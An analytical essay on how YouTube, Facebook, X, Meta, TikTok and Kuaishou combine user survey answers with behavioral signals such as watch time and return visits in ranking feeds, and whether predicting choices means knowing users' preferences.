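In 2011 YouTube's engineers learned that people often click on a video without really watching it. In a 2021 post for YouTube, Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building the recommendation system, gives the example of a tennis fan who is looking for Wimbledon highlights but keeps opening videos of people talking about the match in their bedrooms. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its signals, and views immediately fell by 20%. Goodrow says the company believed giving viewers value was more important.

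Cunningham and colleagues cite this post as evidence that retention rose in the long term, but the post doesn't mention retention. YouTube had replaced one behavioral signal with a better one, but it had not yet asked viewers what they thought.

Goodrow says watch time is also a flawed measure, because he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model estimates the ratings of people who don't answer the survey.

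Suppose someone watches and rates a 20-minute cooking lesson (five stars), 40 minutes of celebrity gossip (two stars) and a 10-minute comedy sketch (four stars). Their watch time is 70 minutes, but their valued watch time is only the 30 minutes spent on the lesson and the sketch.

Valued watch time still favors long videos. A padded hour-long video rated four stars adds six times as much as a ten-minute video rated five. The measure also excludes little viewing if people rarely give low ratings. If videos rated four stars or higher made up 90% of viewing, it would leave out only a tenth of the minutes. Several workshop participants said it was hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. To spread the answers out, YouTube has used a scale with mostly positive options, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

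The ratings may also miss the kind of regret Goodrow describes. He could give each of those late-night videos four stars and still wish he had spent the evening on something else. YouTube has also asked people to rate their experience for the whole day, which comes closer to measuring that regret.

In 2015, YouTube began demoting sensational, tabloid-style videos. The results are the best public evidence that it gained by showing people less of something tempting. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, according to an account by Goodrow that Cunningham and colleagues cite. By three months it had recovered and was higher than among users who still had the old ranking. In a later post, from 2021, Goodrow put the gain at 0.5% over two and a half months. YouTube might well have dropped the change if it had tested it for only one or two weeks before launch.

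YouTube also overrules surveys. Goodrow writes that YouTube doesn't want to recommend videos claiming the Earth is flat, even though someone may be very satisfied with them. In 2019, YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, using models trained on the judgments of human evaluators. In the United States, watch time on recommended borderline videos from channels people didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. Goodrow told Tubefilter (2021) that satisfaction is the most important thing for the system "after responsibility".

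YouTube still describes its aim in similar terms. In remarks reported by Search Engine Journal, YouTube's Todd Beaupré says the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. Mozilla argues that YouTube continues to put engagement ahead of people's well-being. Goodrow's post can't settle the dispute because it gives no weights for the signals. Goodrow writes only that the importance of each signal depends on the viewer, so outsiders can't tell how often a predicted survey answer changes what YouTube recommends.

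### Facebook: meaningful interactions and "worth your time"

Facebook was already using surveys when *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, 2015) listed likes, clicks, comments and shares among the main factors in Facebook's ranking. The company has also used professional raters to score how well posts inform, connect or entertain people.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable, and thought this would be good for the business in the long term. The new goal seemed to reflect users' considered preferences, but the system still relied heavily on predicting their behavior, and gave more weight to actions such as comments.

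Facebook's surveys found little change in how people felt. In a 2018 test described by Cunningham and colleagues, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those who had not had it for six months. If the two groups were the same size, a survey that large would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations. The change therefore probably had little or no effect on average well-being, though it could have helped some people and harmed others.

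Ranking by predicted behavior seems to have given users something they wanted. *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (Techdirt, 2021) describes a February 2018 experiment in which a Facebook researcher almost completely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users. Engagement fell significantly and people hid 50% more posts. Hiding a post is a fairly direct way to tell Facebook it was unwelcome, so the behavioral and stated signals agreed here. Facebook also earned more from advertising in the test because people scrolled further to find what they wanted, so short-term revenue was a poor guide to users' preferences.

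In May 2019 Facebook began asking people whether links were "worth your time". It extended the question to photos and videos in August, according to *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Facebook, 2019). Gupta (2021) says in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* that the company used the answers to rank posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, using predicted answers to help rank political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

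A Facebook analysis from 2022 found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3% when Facebook added feedback, such as taps on the X button in the corner of a post, to a model that predicted dislikes. The share of inflammatory posts that went viral fell by 8 to 10%.

### Posts that users called bad for the world

The clearest known conflict between survey answers and use at Facebook came in 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that they were more likely to call widely seen posts bad.

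The team trained a model to predict these answers and demoted posts that users would probably call bad. In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary said the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", so the team tried a second version that demoted more posts but pushed each one down less. This version left a larger number of objectionable posts in people's feeds and did not reduce sessions or time spent. Facebook approved it.

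Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne said the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. His statement is compatible with the internal summary, since Facebook also considered what people said about the posts. But the fall in sessions was enough to make the team look for a weaker version. Roose and colleagues do not report the size of the fall, so it's hard to judge how much use Facebook was unwilling to give up.

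In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a fall in visits would be a warning sign that users had lost something they valued. It would be weaker evidence if people had been opening Facebook out of habit or to see the latest outrage.

The survey question also measured users' views of what is good for the world, which can differ from what they want to see. A person can enjoy a vicious joke about a politician and want more like it, yet still think it is bad for the world. Demoting the joke would then serve the person's view of what is good for society but make their feed somewhat less enjoyable. Workshop participants said that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get significantly different answers.

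Companies can also choose a survey question because of the result they expect it to give. Cunningham and colleagues say a platform can experiment with wording until it finds a harmless-sounding question that justifies a more controversial demotion. They report that former Facebook employees said the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook used the survey partly to support a policy it already had reason to want.

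### News, defaults and Instagram sessions

Facebook has also relied less on engagement when ranking particular subjects. In 2021 it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. It also showed people less news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines 5.2 million posts from 40 news organizations and finds that reactions to news fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to other pages rose. Reactions to news increased again after Facebook ended the policy in 2025. Much of the fall came from Facebook's decision to show less news, so the fall alone is not evidence that users lost interest in it.

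Court documents show that defaults matter on social media as they do in retirement plans. Massachusetts's 2023 lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's parent company, quotes a 2021 internal document about hiding the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people turned this feature on when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. Meta could have used the two figures to support different decisions.

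An internal Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. These documents concern a setting, not the ranking of posts, so they are weak evidence of how Meta weighed surveys against visits in its feeds.

Meta still ranks Facebook's feed partly by predictions based on "worth your time" surveys, and it has built newer survey models since 2025. But it continues to report increased use as success. In July 2026 it told investors that its largest update yet to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, had increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%, according to TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram*. The company was facing lawsuits over social media addiction at the time.

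### X: "unregretted user-seconds"

Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, has said that the platform aims to maximize "unregretted user-seconds". In January 2025 he complained that X was promoting too much negativity, which increased the time people spent there but not the time they were glad to have spent.

If someone uses X for 30 minutes and regrets 10 of them, only 20 minutes count toward this goal. To measure it, X would need evidence of which minutes people regret. It could ask them, as YouTube does, or assume that some actions indicate regret.

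X has published much of its ranking code, but for a long time outsiders could check only part of it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the 2025 release and found 13 places where the live system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders also can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

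Later releases filled in some of the gaps. In January 2026 xAI, Musk's AI company, published *X For You Feed Algorithm*, in which the ranking score is still a weighted sum of predicted actions. According to Slashdot, X added the weights and more of the ranking code in August.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the August code, counts about sixty predictions. Its examples include whether a person will like the post, reply, follow the author or press "not interested", and how many seconds they will spend looking at it. None of these is a survey answer or a direct measure of regret. Pressing "not interested" comes closest to measuring regret, though people can press it on a post they looked at for only a second.

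X gives its "not interested" button a large negative weight. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick reports that the weight went from −43.2 points in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, when a like was worth 0.708. At the December weights, a 1% predicted chance of "not interested" lowers a post's score by 0.557 points, about as much as a 79% chance of a like would raise it.

The rise in the "not interested" weight overstates how much more the button now counts, because X has also raised the weight of a like. If a like was worth 0.5 when "not interested" was worth −43.2, the button's weight was about 86 times that of a like. By December the ratio had fallen to about 79.

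Musk and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said in June that the algorithm needed a rethink, according to *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026). In July X began giving more visibility to posts from people who follow each other. Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) quotes Bier as explaining that the system had lacked data on these mutual follows, which made replies feel "like a battleground" full of strangers. Bier's complaint was about how X felt to use, and he mentioned no survey in that explanation.

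In October Musk described new models intended to better predict how long people will view a post and which posts they will read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) says X did not explain when it would introduce them or how much influence they would have. YouTube made a similar shift toward watch time in 2012, then found that it also needed to ask people whether that time was worthwhile. Read time has the same limitation, because someone can finish an infuriating thread and regret reading it.

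By December X was also labeling posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, predicted replies do not count toward the rank of a post with the label for replies. Mick thinks this is probably in effect but could not confirm it, because the public code leaves out the final switch. The code also has a rule that X calls "negativity", which would apply a 70% cut to a stranger's post if it had more than seven reposts per 100 likes or far more link clicks than usual. This rule seems close to Musk's stated aim, but X had it switched off.

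People are spending much more time on X, though this doesn't show that they regret less of that time. Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, shows a marked rise from about July in data from the analytics company SensorTower. By late November, time spent on X was nearly 40% higher than at the start of the year, while Instagram, YouTube and TikTok were broadly steady in the United States (EconoTimes, *X user time rises nearly 40% since January, newsletter finds*, 2026).

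Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026) adds that the number of daily users hardly changed for most of that period and rose by about 8% in November. Sternstein considered the World Cup, geopolitical tension and the American elections as explanations, but none fits the whole pattern, and the data may be faulty. The study of 715 X users and their values can't show whether the time was well spent either, because its data come from September and October 2024. But it does give a reason for caution about replies, since the posts people replied to, like those the algorithm promoted, often expressed values at odds with their own.

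### Whether satisfied users return

Companies often reply to critics that satisfied users come back, so serving people well is also good business. If that is always true, a platform that waits long enough to see the effect never has to choose between better survey answers and higher retention.

Some long experiments support this. Facebook removed several quality measures, including those that demoted clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most metrics and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Similarly, YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos reduced engagement at first and increased it later.

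These experiments tested judgments about quality, which may differ from what each user says they want. The evidence for surveys is thinner. At the workshop, people from several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that others did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this. If companies tend to keep the survey questions that predict retention and drop the rest, satisfaction and retention will look more closely linked than they are.

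Strong evidence also supports engagement ranking. Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and these users spend much less time on the platform and return less often. In a three-month experiment in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Companies can cite this as evidence that people value the ranking, though habit could also explain it.

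Surveys are also noisier than usage records. The workshop participants agreed that most ranking changes move satisfaction too little for a company to detect reliably. A company would need about 157,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, according to the sample-size formula used earlier. But it can count visits for everyone in an experiment without asking them anything. If a change makes people slightly happier and slightly less likely to visit, the company may detect only the drop in visits.

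Companies have sometimes accepted less engagement. YouTube kept its 2012 change despite the fall in views, and Facebook stopped rewarding comments and shares on political posts. But in the known cases where a company accepted a drop in use and later reported the result, use recovered or grew. No public case clearly shows a company learning that a change users said they valued would permanently reduce return visits, and keeping it anyway. Companies disclose few of their experiments, so such cases may exist.

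Facebook's first "bad for the world" model could have tested whether satisfied users eventually return. Visits fell in early tests, but the published accounts don't include how long those tests lasted. Facebook chose a version that avoided the loss, so we can't tell from this evidence whether visits would have recovered, as watch time did at YouTube.

The companies' reply is weakest for people who want to use a platform less. If someone who scrolls at midnight starts closing the app at eleven and sleeping better, he may be more satisfied with the platform and still visit it less often. A company that judges its ranking by return visits would count this as a failure, even in a long test.

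## How survey answers enter a ranking model

A company that judges its ranking by return visits can still use survey answers to order posts, but it collects very few answers. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, surveys users on about 0.5% of video views, and they respond less than 2% of the time, as Li, He and colleagues report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026). That comes to fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. A ranking system needs a score for every post it might show, so it has to predict the missing answers.

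Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop of seven platforms, five of which were already using survey questions about individual items. The published systems mostly work the same way. The platform asks a sample of users about videos they have just seen and weights the answers to account for differences in who responds. It then trains a survey model to predict how everyone else would answer and uses the predictions to adjust the ranking score.

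### Who answers

A platform first has to decide when to survey users. Meta's surveys can follow any recommended video, including one the person skipped (Bakhshi, Nguyen et al., *Retentive Relevance*, 2026). Kuaishou waits until someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that the answer is based on some actual viewing. But someone who dislikes a video and swipes away after three seconds will usually not be asked about it.

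Some people are also much more willing than others to fill in surveys. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok corrects for this with a separate model that predicts each person's chance of answering from data such as how many surveys they have submitted before. TikTok then weights each answer in inverse proportion to that chance, so an answer from someone with a 2% chance of responding counts five times as much as one from someone with a 10% chance.

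Suppose TikTok asks 1,000 users whether they liked a video. Half are keen users, who answer 10% of the time, and half are reluctant users, who answer 2% of the time. If 80% of the keen users and 50% of the reluctant users liked the video, TikTok will get 40 likes in 50 answers from keen users and 5 likes in 10 answers from reluctant ones. The unweighted share of likes is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Weighting each answer by the inverse of the group's response rate, which is 10 for keen users and 50 for reluctant ones, gives (40 × 10 + 5 × 50) out of 1,000, or 65%, which is the true share.

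The correction made TikTok's predictions more accurate, especially where users were unlikely to answer. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random video that got a particular answer than to a random one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the question about liking a video, AUC rose from 0.742 to 0.766 overall, and from 0.71 to 0.855 in the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely. The test included only people who answered, so it does not measure accuracy for those who never do.

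Weighting cannot fix nonresponse bias if satisfaction itself affects who answers. For example, suppose half the users in a group that looks identical in the data are satisfied. If satisfied users answer 4% of the time and dissatisfied users 1%, then 80% of the answers will be positive. The response model gives everyone in the group the same 2.5% chance of answering, so weighting leaves that 80% unchanged. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) examines this problem in staff surveys and warns that reweighting by known traits can even add bias.

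Randomized tests have a related weakness. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that a new ranking can change who responds to surveys. If the change annoys some users so much that they start ignoring surveys, the average rating could go up.

### Meta's True Interest model

In January 2026, Meta described a survey model for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day, Meta asks a random selection of users "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a five-point scale. Meta weights the answers to account for sampling and nonresponse, and classifies each as a match or no match.

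The survey model is a small layer on top of the main ranking model. Its inputs include the main model's predictions of what the person will do, such as whether they will like or share the video. This design makes good use of scarce survey answers because the main model has already learned from a vast number of actions, and the survey model only has to learn how those actions relate to interest. It might learn that a long watch followed by a share usually means the video matches the person's interests, while a long watch alone often does not.

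A predicted survey answer is partly a reinterpretation of behavior, because the model's inputs include predicted actions. If these were the only inputs, two videos with the same predicted actions would always get the same predicted answer, even if the user would rate them very differently. Meta adds information about the videos and users' interests, which lets the model distinguish some of these cases.

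Meta had previously identified interests with rules of thumb. The survey model raised precision, the share of flagged videos that really match, from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of matching videos that the model flags, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the evaluation matched the viewer's interests, which gives roughly the following results:

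| Out of 1,000 videos | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a match | 369 | 411 |
| Correctly flagged | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |

A rule that never flagged any video would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's old rules. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it flags still do not match.

Survey models can be much weaker than this. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers. Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy differed by subject, for example between cats and politics. A weak model can still improve a feed on average over billions of recommendations, but it will often mispredict a particular person's answer about a particular video.

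Meta also surveys people about their relationships. Its *Friend bubbles enhancing social discovery on Facebook Reels* (2026) describes two models of closeness between friends, one based on survey answers and the other on interactions, which Meta uses to decide whose reactions to show on Reels. The surveys are useful because two sisters who talk on the phone every day may hardly interact on Facebook.

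### From a prediction to a place in the feed

The simplest way to use predicted survey answers is to add them to the usual weighted sum, as TikTok does. Its satisfaction model predicts the answer "I don't like it", so a negative weight would make videos the person would probably dislike rank lower.

Meta gives videos with high predicted interest a modest boost and demotes those with low predicted interest. It also uses the predictions earlier, when the system gathers candidate videos. This matters for niche subjects such as beekeeping, because ranking can only promote videos that the system has already gathered.

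Meta tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings are unsurprising if the test used the same survey question whose answers the model had learned to predict. The rise in engagement is more informative, because it suggests that better-matched videos did not make the feed duller. Meta also says retention improved, but its post does not give the size of the gain.

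Li and colleagues train Kuaishou's ranking model on survey answers directly. The model has a main branch that learns from behavior and a smaller branch that learns only from answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" Keeping the two partly separate prevents the huge volume of behavioral data from outweighing the answers. A further training step teaches the main branch to score satisfying videos higher relative to unsatisfying ones. The system ranks videos for users using only the main branch's score.

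In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, watch time rose by 0.56% and 0.46%, and a seven-day measure of retention rose by about 0.04% in both. A metric that appears to be the response rate also rose, by about 1.6% and 1.7%, so part of the gain in satisfaction could come from a change in who answered.

### Asking whether people will come back

Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta asked people how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts. They compared this question with the interest question and with "Was this video worth your time?", which Facebook had been using since 2019. They ran each survey separately on a large social media platform in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, and each drew between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers.

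The researchers then tested which answers helped predict whether a person would return the next day. Their baseline model already used 28 days of past activity, same-day activity, the person's reactions to the video and demographic details.

| Survey answer added to the model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.830 |
| Likely to return for similar posts | 83.0% | 0.860 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 |
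| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 0.838 |

Only the return question made a statistically significant difference. It helped even more for people with little recorded history, raising AUC from 0.630 to 0.700. The "worth your time" question added nothing for either group.

An improvement of five percentage points is large for one answer about one video, and the video may not fully explain it. People know things about their plans and habits that a log does not contain. Someone who intends to delete the app tonight can truthfully answer "very unlikely" under a video they enjoyed.

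To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a survey model that predicts the chance, p, that a person would say they were likely to return. They left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the model less accurate. The final score is:

final score = base score + boost − demotion

boost = α if p is above 0.76, and otherwise 0

demotion = β × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38, and otherwise 0

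The paper does not give values for α and β. In the following example, α is 0.05, β is 0.5 and both videos are invented:

| | Base score | p | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank video | 0.62 | 0.20 | −0.5 × (0.38 − 0.20) = −0.09 | 0.53 |
| Cooking video | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.60 |

The prank video has the higher base score, but the cooking video ranks first. If both predictions had fallen between 0.38 and 0.76, neither score would have changed.

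Meta set the upper threshold so that about 80% of the videos above it would get a "likely" answer. The target for the lower threshold was 60%, so roughly two in five demotions may be mistakes. The formula limits the effect of these mistakes because a video just below 0.38 is barely demoted.

In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (margin of error 0.026). For someone who opens the app ten times a day, that is about one extra visit a year. Likes rose by 0.169% and skips fell by 0.188%. Complaints changed much more, with reported content falling by 1.36%, negative feedback by 1.53% and taps on "not interested" by 2.6%. The paper labels these changes as both percentages and percentage points, but only a percentage makes sense for a count such as sessions.

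An October 2025 version of the paper by Bakhshi and colleagues described the survey question as a way to capture people's longer-term intentions. The published version keeps "long-term user value" in its subtitle but says that a next-day prediction and a 14-day test cannot establish effects on value over a longer period.

### An authority or a better predictor

Bakhshi and colleagues favor the return question because it predicts what people will do. Gul and Pesendorfer would not object, since their test allows evidence other than choices if it helps predict choices. A defender of considered judgment would instead choose the question whose answer best expresses what the person wants on reflection.

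The two approaches can rank the same videos in opposite orders. Suppose the user who scrolls at midnight watches a video on how to fix a dripping tap and, later that night, his fortieth clip of strangers arguing in parking lots.

| | Worth your time? | Likely to return for more like it? | Effect of the return question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap repair | Completely | Unlikely, because the tap now works | Demotion |
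| Parking lot argument | Not at all | Very likely, because he knows himself | Boost |

The user answers every survey question honestly. A platform that relies on his answer about whether he will return uses that answer to predict his behavior. It gives no weight to his view that the arguments are a waste of time.

Bakhshi and colleagues averaged each user's answers on a topic and found a correlation of 0.63 between the return question and "worth your time". If the averages followed a bell curve, about one in seven of those in the top fifth on the return question would be in the bottom half on "worth your time". The correlation was weaker for subjects such as celebrities and fashion (0.51) than for subjects such as learning and DIY (0.69), so people may expect to come back for celebrity videos that they don't think are worth much of their time.

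Survey answers can also predict return visits without helping a ranking model increase them. Suppose regular users return on 90% of days and occasional users on 30%, whatever they watch. If regular users usually say they are likely to return and occasional users say they are not, the answers will predict visits well, but ranking by them will not increase visits. Bakhshi and colleagues reduce this problem by accounting for past activity, and their experiment found a small increase in sessions.

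The distinction also helps explain an apparent conflict between Meta's two studies. The interest question did not significantly improve predictions of next-day return, yet Meta says that ranking by it improved retention. A single answer may add little to a prediction of whether someone will open the app tomorrow, even if weeks of better-matched videos make that person somewhat more likely to return. A company that dropped every question that failed the prediction test could therefore discard one that would have improved retention when used for ranking.

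A survey question's apparent link to retention can also be partly due to chance. Cunningham and colleagues report that the link depends on the question's wording, the measure of retention (views or sessions, for instance), and the period measured. A team that tried ten wordings against four measures would test 40 combinations, and about two would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if none reflected a real link.

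A platform that only wants to predict return visits may not need surveys. Pinterest, where people save images and links to boards, does survey its users, according to Social Media Today, and two of its employees helped write the workshop paper, which recommends wider use of questions about individual items. But *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest method that relies on behavior, promoting items that a person will probably save and come back to. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* looks for other actions of this kind by searching for behavior that comes before a light user, active on at most one day a week, becomes active on at least three days. There is as much reason to include an action that passes this test in the ranking score as a survey question that passes it.

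Researchers also disagree about which signal to use to check the other. Li and colleagues support their questionnaire by showing that people who said they were satisfied with a video had also watched and interacted with it more than usual. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) treats questionnaire answers from the same system as an approximate ground truth and measures how far behavioral signals differ from them. Each check is reasonable alone, but combining them is nearly circular. If the answers are trusted because they agree with behavior, that is a weak reason to prefer them when the two disagree.

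### Whether the two coincide

Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta say that ranking by the return question creates "natural alignment" between users' experience and the platform's growth, so a platform does not have to choose between them. In their experiment, complaints fell and sessions rose. At Kuaishou, satisfaction, watch time and retention all improved. Yu and colleagues say that the share of TikTok users who report liking a video is strongly correlated with the number of daily users. When TikTok improved its survey model, dislikes fell by 0.81%, and retention rose by 0.01% in a longer test.

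There is good reason to expect this agreement, at least at first. If only about 39% of videos match a viewer's interests, as Meta's figures imply, a platform can replace many of the others with videos that people both enjoy more and return for. Conflicts should become more common once the platform has replaced the obvious mismatches and has to choose between the tap repair video and the parking lot argument. Tests of one or two weeks on feeds with many mismatches are unlikely to reveal these conflicts.

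A company could test for this conflict by ranking one random group's videos by predicted answers to the return question and another's by predicted answers to "worth your time", then asking both groups both questions for six months. If the groups visited equally often and gave similar answers, the results would support Meta's claim. If the group with the return ranking visited more but found fewer videos worth its time, the return question would have predicted visits at the expense of people's own judgment of the videos.

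The result would also show how many visits the company would lose by ranking on "worth your time", and the company would have to decide how large a loss to accept. A company that gave real weight to people's judgment would accept some loss. The return question cannot measure how users would benefit, because someone who was happier visiting less often would answer "unlikely", and the model would demote the videos that had left them content.

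## Whether predicting behavior better means knowing the user better

When a system correctly predicts that someone will come back for clips they call a waste of time, it is tempting to say that it understands them better than they do. *better than they know themselves* (2025) collects public claims of this kind, such as the headline "Google knows you better than you know yourself". The argument behind such claims has three steps:

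1. The system predicts a user's choices better than the user does.
2. A user's choices show what the user prefers.
3. So the system knows the user's preferences better than the user does.

### Predicting choices better than the chooser

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that a system can predict users' choices better than they can. In the study, 50 people saw pairs of invented emails and chose which one they would rather have an AI draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort of writing them, the importance of the sender, and type. Afterwards, the participants ranked these four factors. On average they put urgency first, but urgency had no relationship with their choices, while effort had a strong one (a correlation of about 0.6).

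A rule that weighted the factors by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, and one that used weights drawn from their behavior predicted 61.3%, a difference of about 27 of the 750 choices. The error in the rankings was also smaller than it seems, because urgency and effort nearly tied, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18.

Lai and colleagues' participants misjudged the reasons for their choices. That is different from misjudging what they would choose, which the study did not ask them to predict. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, note that people usually know the result of an intuitive decision ("those nachos are better") but often can't see how they reached it.

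Users sometimes know things that the log doesn't contain, as Meta's survey question about returning showed. Still, a platform with years of records can probably predict tonight's clicks better than most users could, so the rest of the argument is worth considering on that assumption.

### Accuracy scored against behavior

Suppose a streaming service offers Ruth, the viewer who lists documentaries and watches comedies, 100 titles over a year. She watches 60 of them. On reflection she would choose 50, and 35 titles are in both groups. The service correctly predicts which titles she will watch. Ruth expects to follow her list, so she predicts that she will watch the 50 she would choose on reflection.

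| | Agrees with what Ruth watches | Agrees with what Ruth would choose on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| The service's predictions | 100% | 60% |
| Ruth's forecast | 60% | 100% |

The service knows Ruth better than she knows herself if the standard is what she watches, but the reverse is true if the standard is what she thinks on reflection. The service's predictions of her viewing are already perfect, so improving them can't settle which standard is right. Citing their accuracy as proof that the service knows her preferences assumes that choices show preferences, which is the claim that needs support. Checking Ruth's survey answers against more of her survey answers would be circular in the same way.

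Some economists define a preference as whatever a person chooses. Under that definition, predicting choices better does mean knowing the user's preferences better, but this only restates that the service predicts choices well. If "preference" means anything more, linking choices to preferences requires evidence other than behavior, because behavior alone is compatible with any set of wants.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to keep only a few small bags at home, as a compromise between craving them and wanting to eat sensibly. The pantry orders bigger bags, then more of them, and the owner eats them all. Each order confirms the pantry's predictions, yet the owner would be partly glad to have it taken away.

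The same paper gives the example of baseball umpires, who call a strike zone that is shorter and wider than the rectangle in the rulebook. A model trained on their calls would predict the umpires very well but reproduce the wrong shape. That error is easy to catch, because anyone with a record of where the ball went can check the model against the rulebook. There is no equivalent standard for Ruth's preferences, so checking a model of them requires combining several imperfect sources.

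Cases where the system's prediction differs from the user's would be a good source of evidence. A service could pick films that its model predicts a member will value but the member expects to dislike, and films where the reverse is true. Members would watch a random selection of these and say a week later whether they were glad they had. If their answers mostly matched the model's predictions, the model would have contained information about them that they lacked. The pantry would sometimes pass this test, since it also orders samples of foods that its owner has never heard of but turns out to like.

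A judgment made a week later is still self-reported, and what the service recommended in the meantime may have influenced it. Experiments that change how much people use a service provide a further check. In one cited by Morewedge and colleagues, researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, they spent 22% less time on Facebook than before and reported greater well-being, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. A model of their clicks could have predicted that use perfectly without showing that part of it was habitual.

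### Whether prediction favors impulses

Critics of behavioral prediction often say that it favors people's impulses over their intentions. Morewedge and colleagues argue that algorithms learn from preferences at the moment of decision and miss the ones people have beforehand or afterward. The systems therefore learn what is most immediately rewarding, along with habits that people may never have endorsed.

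Their main example is weaker than they make it sound. They write that Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and end up streaming lowbrow ones, but the study they cite, by Milkman and colleagues, looked at DVD rentals at Quickflix and found only small differences.

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hurried choices produce a more biased algorithm than careful ones. It focused on people's tendency to favor members of their own group, which psychologists find is stronger in snap decisions. Participants chose four films from 42 that strangers had supposedly recommended. The researchers randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

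The researchers then trained one model on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same people.

| Advantage for recommendations from the participant's own group | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' choices, mixed sample (981 people) | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Participants' choices, white men only (753 people) | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
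| Model's ranking, mixed sample | About 1 place | 2.7 places |
| Model's ranking, white men only | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

In the mixed sample, the results fit the theory. Among the white men, hurry did not increase the bias in people's choices, and the bias was not statistically significant with or without hurry. Yet the model trained on hurried choices was still more biased than the one trained on unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues explain that a model averages over many choices, which can expose a small bias hidden by noise. That explains how a model can show a bias that is not apparent in the choices, but not why the model trained on hurried choices was more biased when the hurried choices themselves were not. Each ranking figure also comes from a single trained model, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

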